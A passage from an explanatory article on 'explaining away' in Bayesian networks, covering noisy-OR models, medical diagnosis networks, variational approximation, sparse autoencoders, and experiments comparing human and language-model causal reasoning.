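| no | yes | 0.474 | 0.249 |
| yes | yes | 0.053 | 0.277 |

The last column gives a 22 percent chance that the alarm went off with neither a burglary nor an earthquake, which is impossible here, and makes the two occurring together five times too probable. It also fails to capture explaining away. If Holmes confirms an earthquake, the true probability of a burglary falls to 0.10, but in the independent version it stays at 0.526.

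The error can grow with the number of causes. With ten possible causes, each with a prior of one in a thousand, the independent version gives a 35 percent chance that none occurred.

Choosing different separate probabilities doesn't solve this, because an approximation that keeps the causes independent can rule out "neither" only by making one of them certain. A common method is to choose the approximation with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the true posterior. Here the evidence supports burglary and earthquake equally, but the method gives two equally good answers, each of which makes one cause certain and gives the other a probability of 0.10.

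### Large tables and linked parents

We can describe ten independent binary causes with only ten prior probabilities. After we observe their shared effect, describing them fully may take 1,023 probabilities, one for each combination of causes except the last, which we can calculate because all the probabilities sum to 1.

The effect's conditional probability table grows just as quickly. Ciaramita and Johnson's example is the word "line", which has 25 senses in WordNet. Its table has two entries for each combination of senses, or 2²⁶ in all. At eight bytes per entry, the table for this one word takes up about 537 megabytes. Most of the entries are equal, so they avoided storing such tables by using a rule that needs only two numbers. A noisy-OR is almost as compact, with 26 numbers for 25 causes and a leak.

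Compact tables save storage, but inference can still be slow. Standard exact algorithms work on a modified graph:

1. Link every pair of nodes that share a child, and ignore the direction of the arrows. This is the "moral graph", so called because it marries the parents.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it.
3. Find the cliques, which are groups of nodes that all have links to each other, and do the calculation with a table for each clique.

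The new links between parents allow for the dependence created by observing their child. They also put a node and all its parents into the same clique, so the clique containing "line" and its senses has at least 26 nodes. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest clique.

Message passing avoids building these cliques, but it isn't reliable in networks with loops, and two diseases that share two symptoms are enough to form a loop. Pearl warned that messages could circulate around such a loop indefinitely and would probably never settle on a consistent answer.

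### Deleting what nobody observed

Ciaramita and Johnson's network for a verb contains only the words that occurred with it and the ancestors of those words. Leaving out the rest of WordNet doesn't change the probabilities of the classes that remain. To see why, take a node A with two children, B and C, and suppose that nobody has observed C. To find the joint probability of A and B, we sum over the states of C:

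P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) × Σ_C P(C | A) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The sum is 1 because C must be in one of its states. We can therefore delete any unobserved node without children, and then any unobserved parent this leaves childless. In the small WordNet for "eat", suppose only "apple" has occurred. We can delete the other four words, then ESSENCE, FLESH, BREAD and DAIRY, and finally COGNITION, which leaves FOOD, FRUIT and "apple".

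This works only because the program leaves missing words unset instead of setting them to false. An observed word keeps all its senses, so a verb with many ambiguous objects can still have a large network.

### Diagnosing several diseases at once

Medical diagnosis raises the same problem on a larger scale. Quick Medical Reference (QMR) was one of the largest medical expert systems of the 1980s. Researchers at Stanford turned it into a Bayesian network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. In the network, the diseases are independent, a patient can have any number of them, and each finding depends on its possible causes through a leaky noisy-OR.

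Jaakkola and Jordan studied 48 difficult cases for the QMR-DT network in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011, first published in 1999). The largest clique had a median size of about 151 nodes, and a table for a clique of that size would have more than 10⁴⁵ entries.

Heckerman had found a faster exact method for this kind of network, called Quickscore, which he described in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 2013), a paper first written in 1989. It takes advantage of the fact that absent findings are easy to handle in a noisy-OR. If disease i has prior pᵢ and strength vᵢ, the sum over all combinations of diseases reduces to one product:

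P(finding absent) = (1 − λ) × (1 − v₁p₁) × (1 − v₂p₂) × …

For Holmes's original alarm, with strengths of 0.8 and a leak of 0.05, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.804, so the probability that the alarm sounds is 0.196. This is the same total as before, but calculated without listing the four cases. If there is a burglary, the probability of an alarm is 1 − 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.92 = 0.825. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.825 / 0.196 = 0.42 for a burglary given the alarm, also as before.

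With two findings present, the calculation has four terms:

P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

Each term is still a simple product, but every further finding that is present doubles the number of terms, to 512 for nine findings and about a million for twenty. An absent finding only adds factors to the existing products. The running time is therefore proportional to

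(number of diseases) × (number of absent findings) × 2^(number of present findings)

The expensive findings are the ones that produce explaining away, since absent findings leave the causes in a noisy-OR independent.

On a Macintosh II, Heckerman's program, Quickscore, usually handled nine present findings in under a minute. It finished a quarter of the 400 cases in QMR's test library within 15 minutes each. But Jaakkola and Jordan's difficult cases had a median of 36 present findings, and one had 61. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. Faster computers can handle more findings, but they don't remove the limit, because each additional present finding doubles the work.

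Heckerman also acknowledged that real diseases can cause one another and that some findings cause diseases. For example, a history of alcoholism tends to cause cirrhosis. Quickscore does not extend easily to diseases that depend on each other.

An inference method that is fast for every network may not exist. Jaakkola and Jordan cite proofs that both exact inference (Gregory Cooper, 1990) and approximate inference (Paul Dagum and Michael Luby, 1993) are NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly. But Jaakkola and Jordan stress that approximations can still work well for many networks that are too large for exact methods, as approximations do in fluid mechanics.

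### Variational approximation

Jaakkola and Jordan's own solution was to make present findings as easy to handle as absent ones. They rewrote the noisy-OR with a sum x, which adds up a contribution −log(1 − vᵢ) from each disease that is present and −log(1 − λ) from the leak. Then

P(finding absent) = e^(−x) and P(finding present) = 1 − e^(−x)

The first expression splits into a separate factor for each disease, but the second doesn't. However, the logarithm of the second expression is a curve that flattens as x increases, so any line that touches it lies on or above it everywhere else. Replacing the curve with such a line of slope ξ gives an upper bound:

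P(finding present) ≤ e^(ξx − c)

where c depends only on ξ. This bound does split into one factor per disease. The finding now changes the odds of each disease separately and no longer connects them, so Jaakkola and Jordan describe it as "delinked" from the graph. The slope is a variational parameter, a number that the program adjusts to make the approximation as good as possible, in this case by making the upper bound as low as it can.

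For Holmes's alarm, the lowest upper bound on the probability of an alarm is 0.48, far above the true 0.196, and the approximate probability of a burglary is 0.26 instead of 0.42. If the slope stays fixed, confirming an earthquake leaves the probability of a burglary at 0.26. If the program chooses the slope again with the earthquake known, that probability falls to 0.13, close to the correct 0.12. The approximation therefore still shows some explaining away, but only because the program readjusts the slope to all the evidence.

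Two strong causes are a hard case for this method because the line is accurate near only one value of x, and x changes a lot depending on which of the two causes are present. If many diseases each contribute a little, x is more predictable, so the approximation should be better.

Jaakkola and Jordan delinked only some of the findings. To choose which, their program started with all of them delinked and measured how much the bound improved when it restored each one. It then used Quickscore for the 8 or 12 findings that improved the bound most and kept the approximation for the rest.

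Four of the 48 cases had few enough findings for an exact comparison. The exact method took 26.9 seconds on average, and the approximation took 0.11 seconds with 8 findings handled exactly. A doctor who wanted to find the 20 most probable diseases would have had to check the top 23 on the approximate list. If the delinked findings had been ignored, the doctor would have had to check more than 50.

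The harder cases had no exact answers to compare with, so Jaakkola and Jordan used long runs of a random sampling method and kept the 24 cases in which its estimates fell approximately within their own upper and lower bounds. In those cases the 20 most probable diseases were among the top 30. This result is weak evidence about the other 24 cases, where the sampling results were unreliable. They also calculated guaranteed ranges for the probability of each disease, but across all 48 cases only about a third of these ranges were narrow, and nearly half gave no information.

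### Priors that cancel explaining away

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, tried to remove explaining away from the model. They illustrated the problem with the house that jumps because of either a truck or an earthquake. After the jump, it is almost certain that exactly one of the two occurred, but treating them as independent would give a probability of one quarter that both occurred and one quarter that neither did.

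Their solution was a "complementary" prior, which makes the causes positively related before the observation, by just enough to cancel the negative relation the observation would create. For two causes, the odds ratio D between them must be 1 / R, where R is the ratio of likelihoods that determines the direction of explaining away.

Not every model allows this, because the same prior has to work for every possible observation. For Holmes's alarm, R is 0.073 if the alarm sounds and 1 if it stays silent. D would have to be about 13.6 in the first case and 1 in the second, so no single prior works. In the earlier logistic example, however, where each cause multiplies the odds of the effect by 4, R is 0.68 whether or not the effect occurs, so a prior with D of about 1.48 keeps the causes independent in both cases.

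Hinton and colleagues arranged logistic units in layers and showed that an infinite stack of further layers, all with the same connection weights, supplies exactly the right prior. With this prior, a program given an image can infer each layer's units separately, in a single pass. The infinite network is equivalent to a simple two-layer network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, which they could train efficiently.

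They then trained a deep network one layer at a time. They learned the first layer's weights as if all the layers above shared them, froze those weights, and used the layer's output as data for the next. Once the higher layers have different weights, the prior no longer cancels explaining away exactly, so the fast inference becomes approximate again.

After further training of all the layers together, the network misread 1.25 percent of a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits. In 2006, the best competing method without built-in knowledge of image geometry misread 1.4 percent. The network's method suits a program that can choose its own hidden causes. Holmes couldn't use it, because burglaries and earthquakes are independent in his example.

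### Fast encoders and lost competition

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder expresses the list of numbers inside a model at some point in a text as a combination of a few "features", ideally recognisable concepts. There are more features available than numbers in the list, so the features' patterns overlap, and several features may account for the same activity.

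Most sparse autoencoders find the features in one quick pass. For each feature, an encoder computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed function to it. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that such encoders can't always recover the right features, even when a slower method could.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, connect this weakness to explaining away. In their example, rain wets both the lawn and the roof, while a sprinkler wets only the lawn. Each has a prior of 0.1. The lawn is wet, and the reading from the roof is either neutral or wet:

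| Method | P(sprinkler), neutral roof | P(sprinkler), wet roof |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Repeated updates | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Best one-pass encoder | 0.139 | 0.064 |

A wet roof should reduce the probability of the sprinkler to about a ninth of what it was, but the one-pass encoder reduces it only by about half. How much the roof should count against the sprinkler depends on the lawn. If the lawn is dry, there is no wetness for rain to explain away, but a weighted sum subtracts the same amount for a wet roof whether or not the lawn is wet. Vafaii and colleagues prove that no encoder of this kind can give the exact probability of a feature for every input if that feature partly overlaps with another. The proof covers several common designs but not TopK, in which features compete for a fixed number of places.

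Their alternative updates its estimates repeatedly, and each active feature reduces the support for features it overlaps with. In their test on artificial data with known, strongly overlapping features, the learned features matched the true ones with a score of 0.69 out of 1 with this competition and 0.28 without it.

On data from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the method was also better than the one-pass encoders at changing one attribute of a concept while leaving others alone. It scored 0.827, against 0.748 for the best encoder trained on the same amount of data. Competition may not explain all of that gain, since the method also learns its features differently. Vafaii and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing a trained encoder with repeated updates did not close the gap, because the encoder had learned poor features.

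Training takes about 12 to 14 times as long as for BatchTopK, a common one-pass design. Even then, the method gives each feature a separate probability, so it can't represent "either rain or the sprinkler, but probably not both". Vafaii and colleagues hope to add links between pairs of features. If the overlap is strong enough, the repeated updates can settle on any one of the competing explanations, as with the burglary and the earthquake.

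## Whether people and language models reason this way

When Holmes hears of the earthquake, his other probabilities determine how much his belief in a burglary should fall. In psychology experiments, people often adjust their beliefs in the right direction, but they tend to adjust by less than they should, and in some experiments they don't adjust at all. Most language models adjust more than people do on the same questions, although that doesn't necessarily make their answers better.

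### Discounting in social psychology

Social psychologists studied this pattern under the name "discounting" well before Kim and Pearl wrote about burglar alarms. Harold Kelley, who analysed how people explain one another's behaviour, wrote about it in the early 1970s. For example, a student's essay praising a politician suggests that the student admires him, but it is weaker evidence if a teacher told the student which side to take.

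Early experiments didn't always find explaining away. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977) told people that a second possible cause of an event was present. This didn't change people's estimates of how likely the first cause was to have influenced the event. They discounted the first cause only if they learned that the second had definitely influenced the event. Fischhoff and Shaklee suggested that people look for one sufficient cause and then dismiss the rest.

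Under the noisy-OR rule, the presence of the second cause alone should account for most of the change. Suppose Holmes knows that burglars broke in and that the alarm sounded. With the numbers from the original alarm example, the probability that the burglars triggered it is 0.97. This falls to 0.83 if he learns that there was also an earthquake, and further, to 0.80, if he learns that the earthquake triggered the alarm.

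For decades researchers disagreed about whether people discount too much or too little. In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick argued that this was mainly because nobody had a clear standard for the right amount. They supplied one by writing people's causal assumptions as probabilities, then varied how common the causes are, whether each is sufficient for the effect, whether they tend to occur together, and how many there are. Most sets of assumptions imply some discounting, but the amount varies and a few imply none. For example, a reader who thinks that teachers usually assign students the side they already favour has less reason to discount the essay as evidence of the student's view. Morris and Larrick also ran two studies that measured both people's assumptions and their inferences, and the results supported their view that some apparent biases are coherent inferences from what people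 assume.

A more basic question is whether people use anything like a causal network. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* (Hall, Ali and colleagues, 2016) tested this with pairs of sentences such as "If the fuse blows, the lights go out" and "If there is a power cut, the lights go out." Participants then learned that there was a power cut and said whether this changed the likelihood of a blown fuse. If they reason with a causal network, the power cut should make a blown fuse seem less likely when they know that the lights went out, and should make no difference otherwise.

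Another theory holds that people list the situations that the sentences allow and treat them as equally likely. Here the sentences allow five combinations of fuse, power cut and lights, and the fuse has blown in two of them. Two combinations include a power cut, and the fuse has blown in one of those. If people reason this way, learning of a power cut should raise their estimate of the probability of a blown fuse from 2/5 to 1/2 when they know nothing about the lights, and leave it at 1/2 when they know the lights are out. The results fitted the causal network better, though one effect it predicts did not appear. That effect was also missing in the earlier experiment that Hall and colleagues were repeating.

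### Two causes of social mobility

Much recent work uses a task from *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (Rehder and Waldmann, 2017). In the condition that later studies reused, 48 undergraduates at New York University read about two causes of a common effect in economics, meteorology or sociology. In one version of the sociology story, high urbanisation causes high social mobility because big cities offer more opportunities. Low interest in religion also causes it, because people without religious restraint pursue wealth more greedily. Other participants read versions with some directions reversed, such as high urbanisation causing low mobility, so participants' existing beliefs about cities should largely have cancelled out.

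Participants judged probabilities with a slider from 0 to 100 while a diagram of the causes stayed on the screen. They correctly judged the effect more likely when more of its causes were present. When they knew that the effect had occurred, they also judged one cause less likely if the other was present than if it was absent, but only by about 10 points.

The stories gave no probabilities, so it is hard to say how large the difference should have been. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) addressed this by finding the network that best fit each person's answers to all the questions in Rehder and Waldmann's data. On average, the fitted networks gave each cause a prior of 0.53. The average settings imply that the effect has a probability of about 0.23 with neither cause, 0.71 with one and 0.95 with both. A network with these values produces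 a difference of about 18 points, so the difference people showed was a little over half the size implied by their answers as a whole. This comparison is rough because it uses averages across people.

When participants knew nothing about the effect, they also erred by judging one cause more likely if the other was present, although the two should have been independent. Psychologists call this a Markov violation, after the independence rule it breaks, and more than a dozen studies have found such violations in various causal structures. It may be related to weak explaining away, because a tendency to think that causes occur together would partly cancel the drop in probability that explaining away requires.

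### An invented fever with stated probabilities

Cruz and colleagues avoided the problem of unstated probabilities by giving participants all the numbers. They recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 37, after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or had limited English. Participants read about three types of mosquito. In a given month, infected mosquitoes of each type bite 70 percent of people. A bite causes Ling fever 90 percent of the time if the mosquito is a Reb, 50 percent if it is a Mar and 10 percent if it is a Murb, and nothing else causes the fever. A purple rash appears in 90 percent of people with the fever and 10 percent of people without it.

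On each trial, participants learned whether someone had the fever, or only whether they had the rash. They then learned whether one type of mosquito, Reb or Mar, had bitten this person, and said whether this made a bite from the other type more likely, less likely or neither. The percentages below come from the ratios that Cruz and colleagues report, and each row covers 74 answers.

| Known about the patient | Other bite | Correct change in points | "Lower" | "Same" | "Higher" |
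|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | confirmed | −3.9 | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Rash | confirmed | −4.6 | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| No fever | confirmed | 0 | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| No rash | confirmed | +4.1 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Fever | ruled out | +16.1 | 1% | 32% | 66% |
| Rash | ruled out | +11.0 | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| No fever | ruled out | 0 | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| No rash | ruled out | −3.9 | 27% | 53% | 20% |

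Participants were fairly good at augmentation. In two thirds of answers, they correctly judged that if someone had the fever but no bite from one type of mosquito, a bite from the other type was more likely. In the ordinary explaining-away case, shown in the first row, only 35 percent of answers were correct, about what guessing would produce.

The two cases weren't equally difficult, however. When a patient has the fever, the probability of a Reb bite is 0.85. Confirming a Mar bite lowers it only to 0.81, while ruling one out raises it to 0.97. This asymmetry comes from the high priors. A patient with the fever has a 75 percent chance of a Mar bite, and the two updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each finding, must average to 0.85, so the rise has to be about three times the drop.

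The fourth row has the strangest result. As with the neighbour who heard no alarm, confirming one cause weakens the evidence against the effect, so a second bite should become slightly more likely. People gave this answer only 7 percent of the time, and more than half the time they gave the opposite one. Cruz and colleagues suggest that people had trouble because the task resembles a double negative, but they want the result replicated before relying on this explanation.

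### Why people explain away too little

#### Association

Rehder and Waldmann describe a rich-get-richer principle, in which people treat causes and effects as mere associates, so the presence of one makes everything linked to it more likely. The answers collected by Cruz and colleagues suggest that people rarely reason only in this way. Someone who did would answer "higher" whenever a bite was confirmed, but only 7 or 8 percent of answers were "higher". They would also answer "lower" when a feverish patient turned out not to have one of the bites, but only one answer in 74 was "lower".

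Pure association therefore can't explain these results. Rehder and Waldmann make the milder proposal that people's inferences combine the causal model with the rich-get-richer principle. When the two imply opposite answers, they could cancel out and produce the many answers of "same". This proposal is harder to test, because it can fit a wide range of results unless it also specifies how much weight each part has.

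#### Too few mental samples

In 2020 Zachary Davis and Bob Rehder proposed a more exact account, the mutation sampler. It assumes that people answer a causal question by mentally visiting possible situations and counting them:

1. Start with a situation that obviously fits the causal story, usually the one where everything is present or the one where everything is absent.
2. Consider a neighbouring situation that differs in one variable. Move there if it is more probable, and only some of the time if it is less probable.
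3. Repeat this a few times, counting each situation on the way.
4. Among the counted situations that match the evidence, find the share in which the cause is present.

The counts would match the true probabilities after thousands of steps, but after only a few they overrepresent the two starting situations, which produces both errors that Rehder and Waldmann found.

Suppose 95 percent of Holmes's samples follow the true probabilities and the other 5 percent are extra copies of the starting situations, half with burglary, earthquake and alarm all present and half with all three absent. The probability of a burglary given the alarm and an earthquake is then 0.33 instead of 0.12, so explaining away is much weaker. When he knows nothing about the alarm, the probability of a burglary is 0.29 with an earthquake and 0.10 without one, although the two are independent. This small bias has a large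 effect because a burglary and an earthquake rarely happen on the same day.

Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, tested the idea with a case that has no obvious starting situation. He taught 112 students about systems of four variables, such as interest rates, trade deficits, retirement savings and job mobility. The first variable causes the two in the middle, and both cause the last. If every cause makes its effect more likely, the obvious starting situations are again "all present" and "all absent". If one of the middle variables instead makes the last one less likely, no situation fits all four causal links, so the sampler has no obvious starting situation.

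The two middle variables should be independent once the first is known. With four positive links, students' judgments of one middle variable shifted by 9.6 points on average depending on the other. With one negative link, the shift was only 2.5 points, which could have been chance. This supports the mutation sampler, but the comparison tested independence rather than explaining away. An associative account might also predict some of the change, because a negative link would counteract the positive association that the shared cause creates between the middle variables.

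Time pressure allows a more direct test, because it should weaken explaining away further if the weakness comes from taking too few samples. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) set deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds. Participants learned the probabilities from 32 example cases. In the version with two causes of one effect, each cause had a prior of 0.5 and a strength of 0.5, and there was no leak.

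| Known in addition to the effect | Correct probability of the cause | Correct change | Average change in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.714 | | |
| The other cause is absent | 1 | +28.6 points | +0.5 points |
| The other cause is present | 0.6 | −11.4 points | +4.9 points |

In this experiment people didn't explain away at all, whatever the deadline, and the result was the same in a second experiment. The deadline did affect the average error across all questions, which was 14.5 points with 6 seconds to answer and 12.6 with 20.

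This counts against the mutation sampler in its original form. Its supporters could reply that people take few samples even when they have plenty of time, so a deadline removes few of them. The evidence also comes from a small group. Kolvoort and colleagues excluded anyone whose answers were off by more than 18 points on average, leaving 26 of 41 participants in the first experiment and 17 of 37 in the second.

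Other evidence fits the idea of sampling better. In *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked people 20 versions of each causal question, all with the same correct answer. One person's answers to the 20 versions typically differed from each other by 11 to 14 points. Random sampling would produce this kind of variation, and according to Rehder, the mutation sampler explained it better than slips of the hand or misread questions. But the experiment used two effects of one cause, so explaining away didn't arise.

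#### Causes that strengthen each other

Cruz and colleagues suggest that people may not think of causes as acting independently, even in an invented story, and might assume that two infected bites together are more dangerous than the noisy-OR rule implies. That assumption would weaken explaining away and could explain some of the "same" answers in the first two rows.

The rows with no fever are the best test of the idea that two bites strengthen each other. If they do, a person with both would be especially likely to be ill, so in someone healthy, confirming one bite should make the other less likely, and ruling one out should make the other more likely. In the third row, 42 percent of answers fit the first prediction, but in the seventh row only 24 percent fit the second.

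Cruz and colleagues sometimes describe this assumption as a positive correlation between the causes, but the two are different. If infected Reb and Mar mosquitoes tended to bite the same people but still caused the fever independently, confirming one bite in a healthy person would make the other more likely. The 42 percent who answered "lower" therefore can't have been relying on a positive correlation.

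Strengthening doesn't explain the strange answers in the fourth row either. Even if Reb and Mar bites together always caused the fever, the correct answer would still be "higher", although the change would be less than half a point. "Lower" was a common answer in all four rows with a confirmed bite, and most common where it was wrong. Some participants may have treated the mosquitoes as competing explanations, so that one confirmed bite made another unnecessary, regardless of what they knew about the fever.

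#### Changes too small to notice

Cruz and colleagues also suggest that people's beliefs are too coarse to register a change of 4 points. In their experiment, the correct answer was clearly the most common only when the change was above 10 points. This explains why participants did better at augmentation than at explaining away, and why they did poorly in the last row. Cruz and colleagues calculated that under a noisy-OR the correct change rarely exceeds 20 points, so people in many earlier experiments may have had to detect a very small change.

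But the size of the correct change can't be the whole explanation. In the time-pressure experiments, ruling out the other cause should have raised the answers by 28.6 points, far more than any change in the fever experiment, but they barely moved. Other differences between the tasks might matter. Cruz and colleagues kept the numbers on the screen and asked directly whether a new fact changed anything, while Kolvoort and colleagues' participants had to remember what they had seen in the example cases and answered each question separately. Nobody has yet varied only the size of the correct change within one task.

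### When a weak effect is not an error

Rehder and Waldmann's participants had to supply their own assumptions about how common the causes were, how strong they were, and what else could produce the effect. Someone who thinks that many other things affect social mobility should explain away only a little. Suppose each cause has a prior of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8, and the effect has occurred. If the leak, the probability that something else produces the effect, is 0.05, one cause is 40 points less probable when the other is present than when it is absent. The difference falls to 21 points with a leak of 0.3 and to 12 with a leak of 0.5, which is close to the 10 points that people showed.

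A small difference is therefore a mistake only if it conflicts with the person's other answers. The fitted networks suggest that it does, because they already include an estimate of how much people attribute to unmentioned causes. Rehder reports another experiment with two causes of one effect in which explaining away was also substantially weaker than in the best-fitting network.

The time-pressure experiments are stronger evidence of an error. In the example cases, the effect never occurred without at least one of the two causes, so participants had no reason to assume a leak. When the effect was present and one cause was absent, the other cause had to be responsible. Participants' answers did not reflect this even when they had 20 seconds to think.

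### Language models on the same questions

Rehder and Waldmann's task is useful for comparing people with language models because it is easy to turn into a prompt. In 2025, Dettki and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini-Pro. Each prompt contained the whole causal story, a few observations and one question to answer with a number from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, followed by Claude and then people. Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did the opposite, rating one cause as more likely when told that both the effect and the other cause were present. When told nothing about the effect, these two models also treated the causes as positively related, as people did to a lesser extent. Claude came closest to treating them as independent, and GPT-4o treated them as slightly negatively related.

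The models also seemed to rely more than people did on what they already knew about the subject. In the networks fitted to people's answers, the strengths of the two causes differed by an average of only 0.12. The difference was at least 0.45 for every model, which suggests that the models found some of the causal claims more plausible than others. The mutation sampler fitted three of the four models better than an ordinary causal network did; the exception was GPT-4o. This doesn't mean that the models take mental samples, because a formula designed to reproduce associative errors can fit any system that makes similar errors.

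A larger study followed with more than 20 models. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, measured explaining away with this score:

EA = P(first cause | effect, second cause absent) − P(first cause | effect, second cause present)

People scored about 0.1, and most models scored higher. Unlike people, most models also treated the causes as independent when given no information about the effect.

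Like the test in Dettki's earlier paper, this score measures the wider gap, the sum of augmentation and explaining away. For Holmes's alarm it is about 0.53, of which 0.30 is the drop when he confirms an earthquake and 0.22 is the rise when he rules one out. For a Reb bite in the fever experiment it would be 0.16, of which only 0.04 is explaining away. A model could get a respectable score mainly by inferring that something must have caused the effect, even if it hardly lowers the probability of one cause when it is told of the other.

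A higher score isn't necessarily better either, since the stories give no probabilities. Dettki and colleagues found that most models treated the stated causes as close to sufficient and left little room for unmentioned ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to assuming that each cause always produces the effect and nothing else can. With priors of 0.5, a perfect reasoner with those assumptions would score 0.5, because it would be certain of the first cause if the second was absent and give it a probability of 0.5 if the second was present. A perfect reasoner who assumed a high leak would score much lower. The gap between people and models may therefore come partly from different readings of the story. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts never said whether to consider other causes.

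The researchers also changed the prompts to test how stable the answers were. Some versions replaced meaningful names like "interest rates" with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", so that the models couldn't rely on what they knew about economics. Others added irrelevant text, either filler Latin or sentences from another story. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, but asking the models to reason step by step before answering largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same answers in all eight combinations of conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was much more consistent when it reasoned first. People saw only the original version, so we can't tell whether the irrelevant text would have affected them as much.

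Getting the direction right is also easier than calculating the amount. *QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on questions with correct numerical answers. It described 30 small Bayesian networks in ordinary English, including all the probabilities, on subjects such as medicine and car insurance. The models did poorly on explaining away, with or without step-by-step reasoning. A system in which a language model only translated the text into a program, and the program did the calculation, did not have this difficulty. These results are too old to show what current models can do, but they show that a model needs to be tested on the numbers as well as the direction.

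### What the prompts leave out

In all these tests, the prompt lists the possible causes, how they relate to the effect and what has been observed. In open-ended problems, finding the other cause is often the hard part. A model that reads a patient's record has to realise that a new drug could have caused the rash before it can judge infection a less likely cause. Rehder and Waldmann's task doesn't test that step, so a model could do very well on the task but fail to think of the drug.

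The prompts don't test whether a model revises its beliefs either. Dettki and colleagues calculated the score from answers to separate prompts, each of which presented all its evidence at once, whereas Holmes was already rushing home when he heard about the earthquake. A model that has argued for one explanation throughout a long conversation may be less likely to abandon it than its answers to two fresh prompts suggest.
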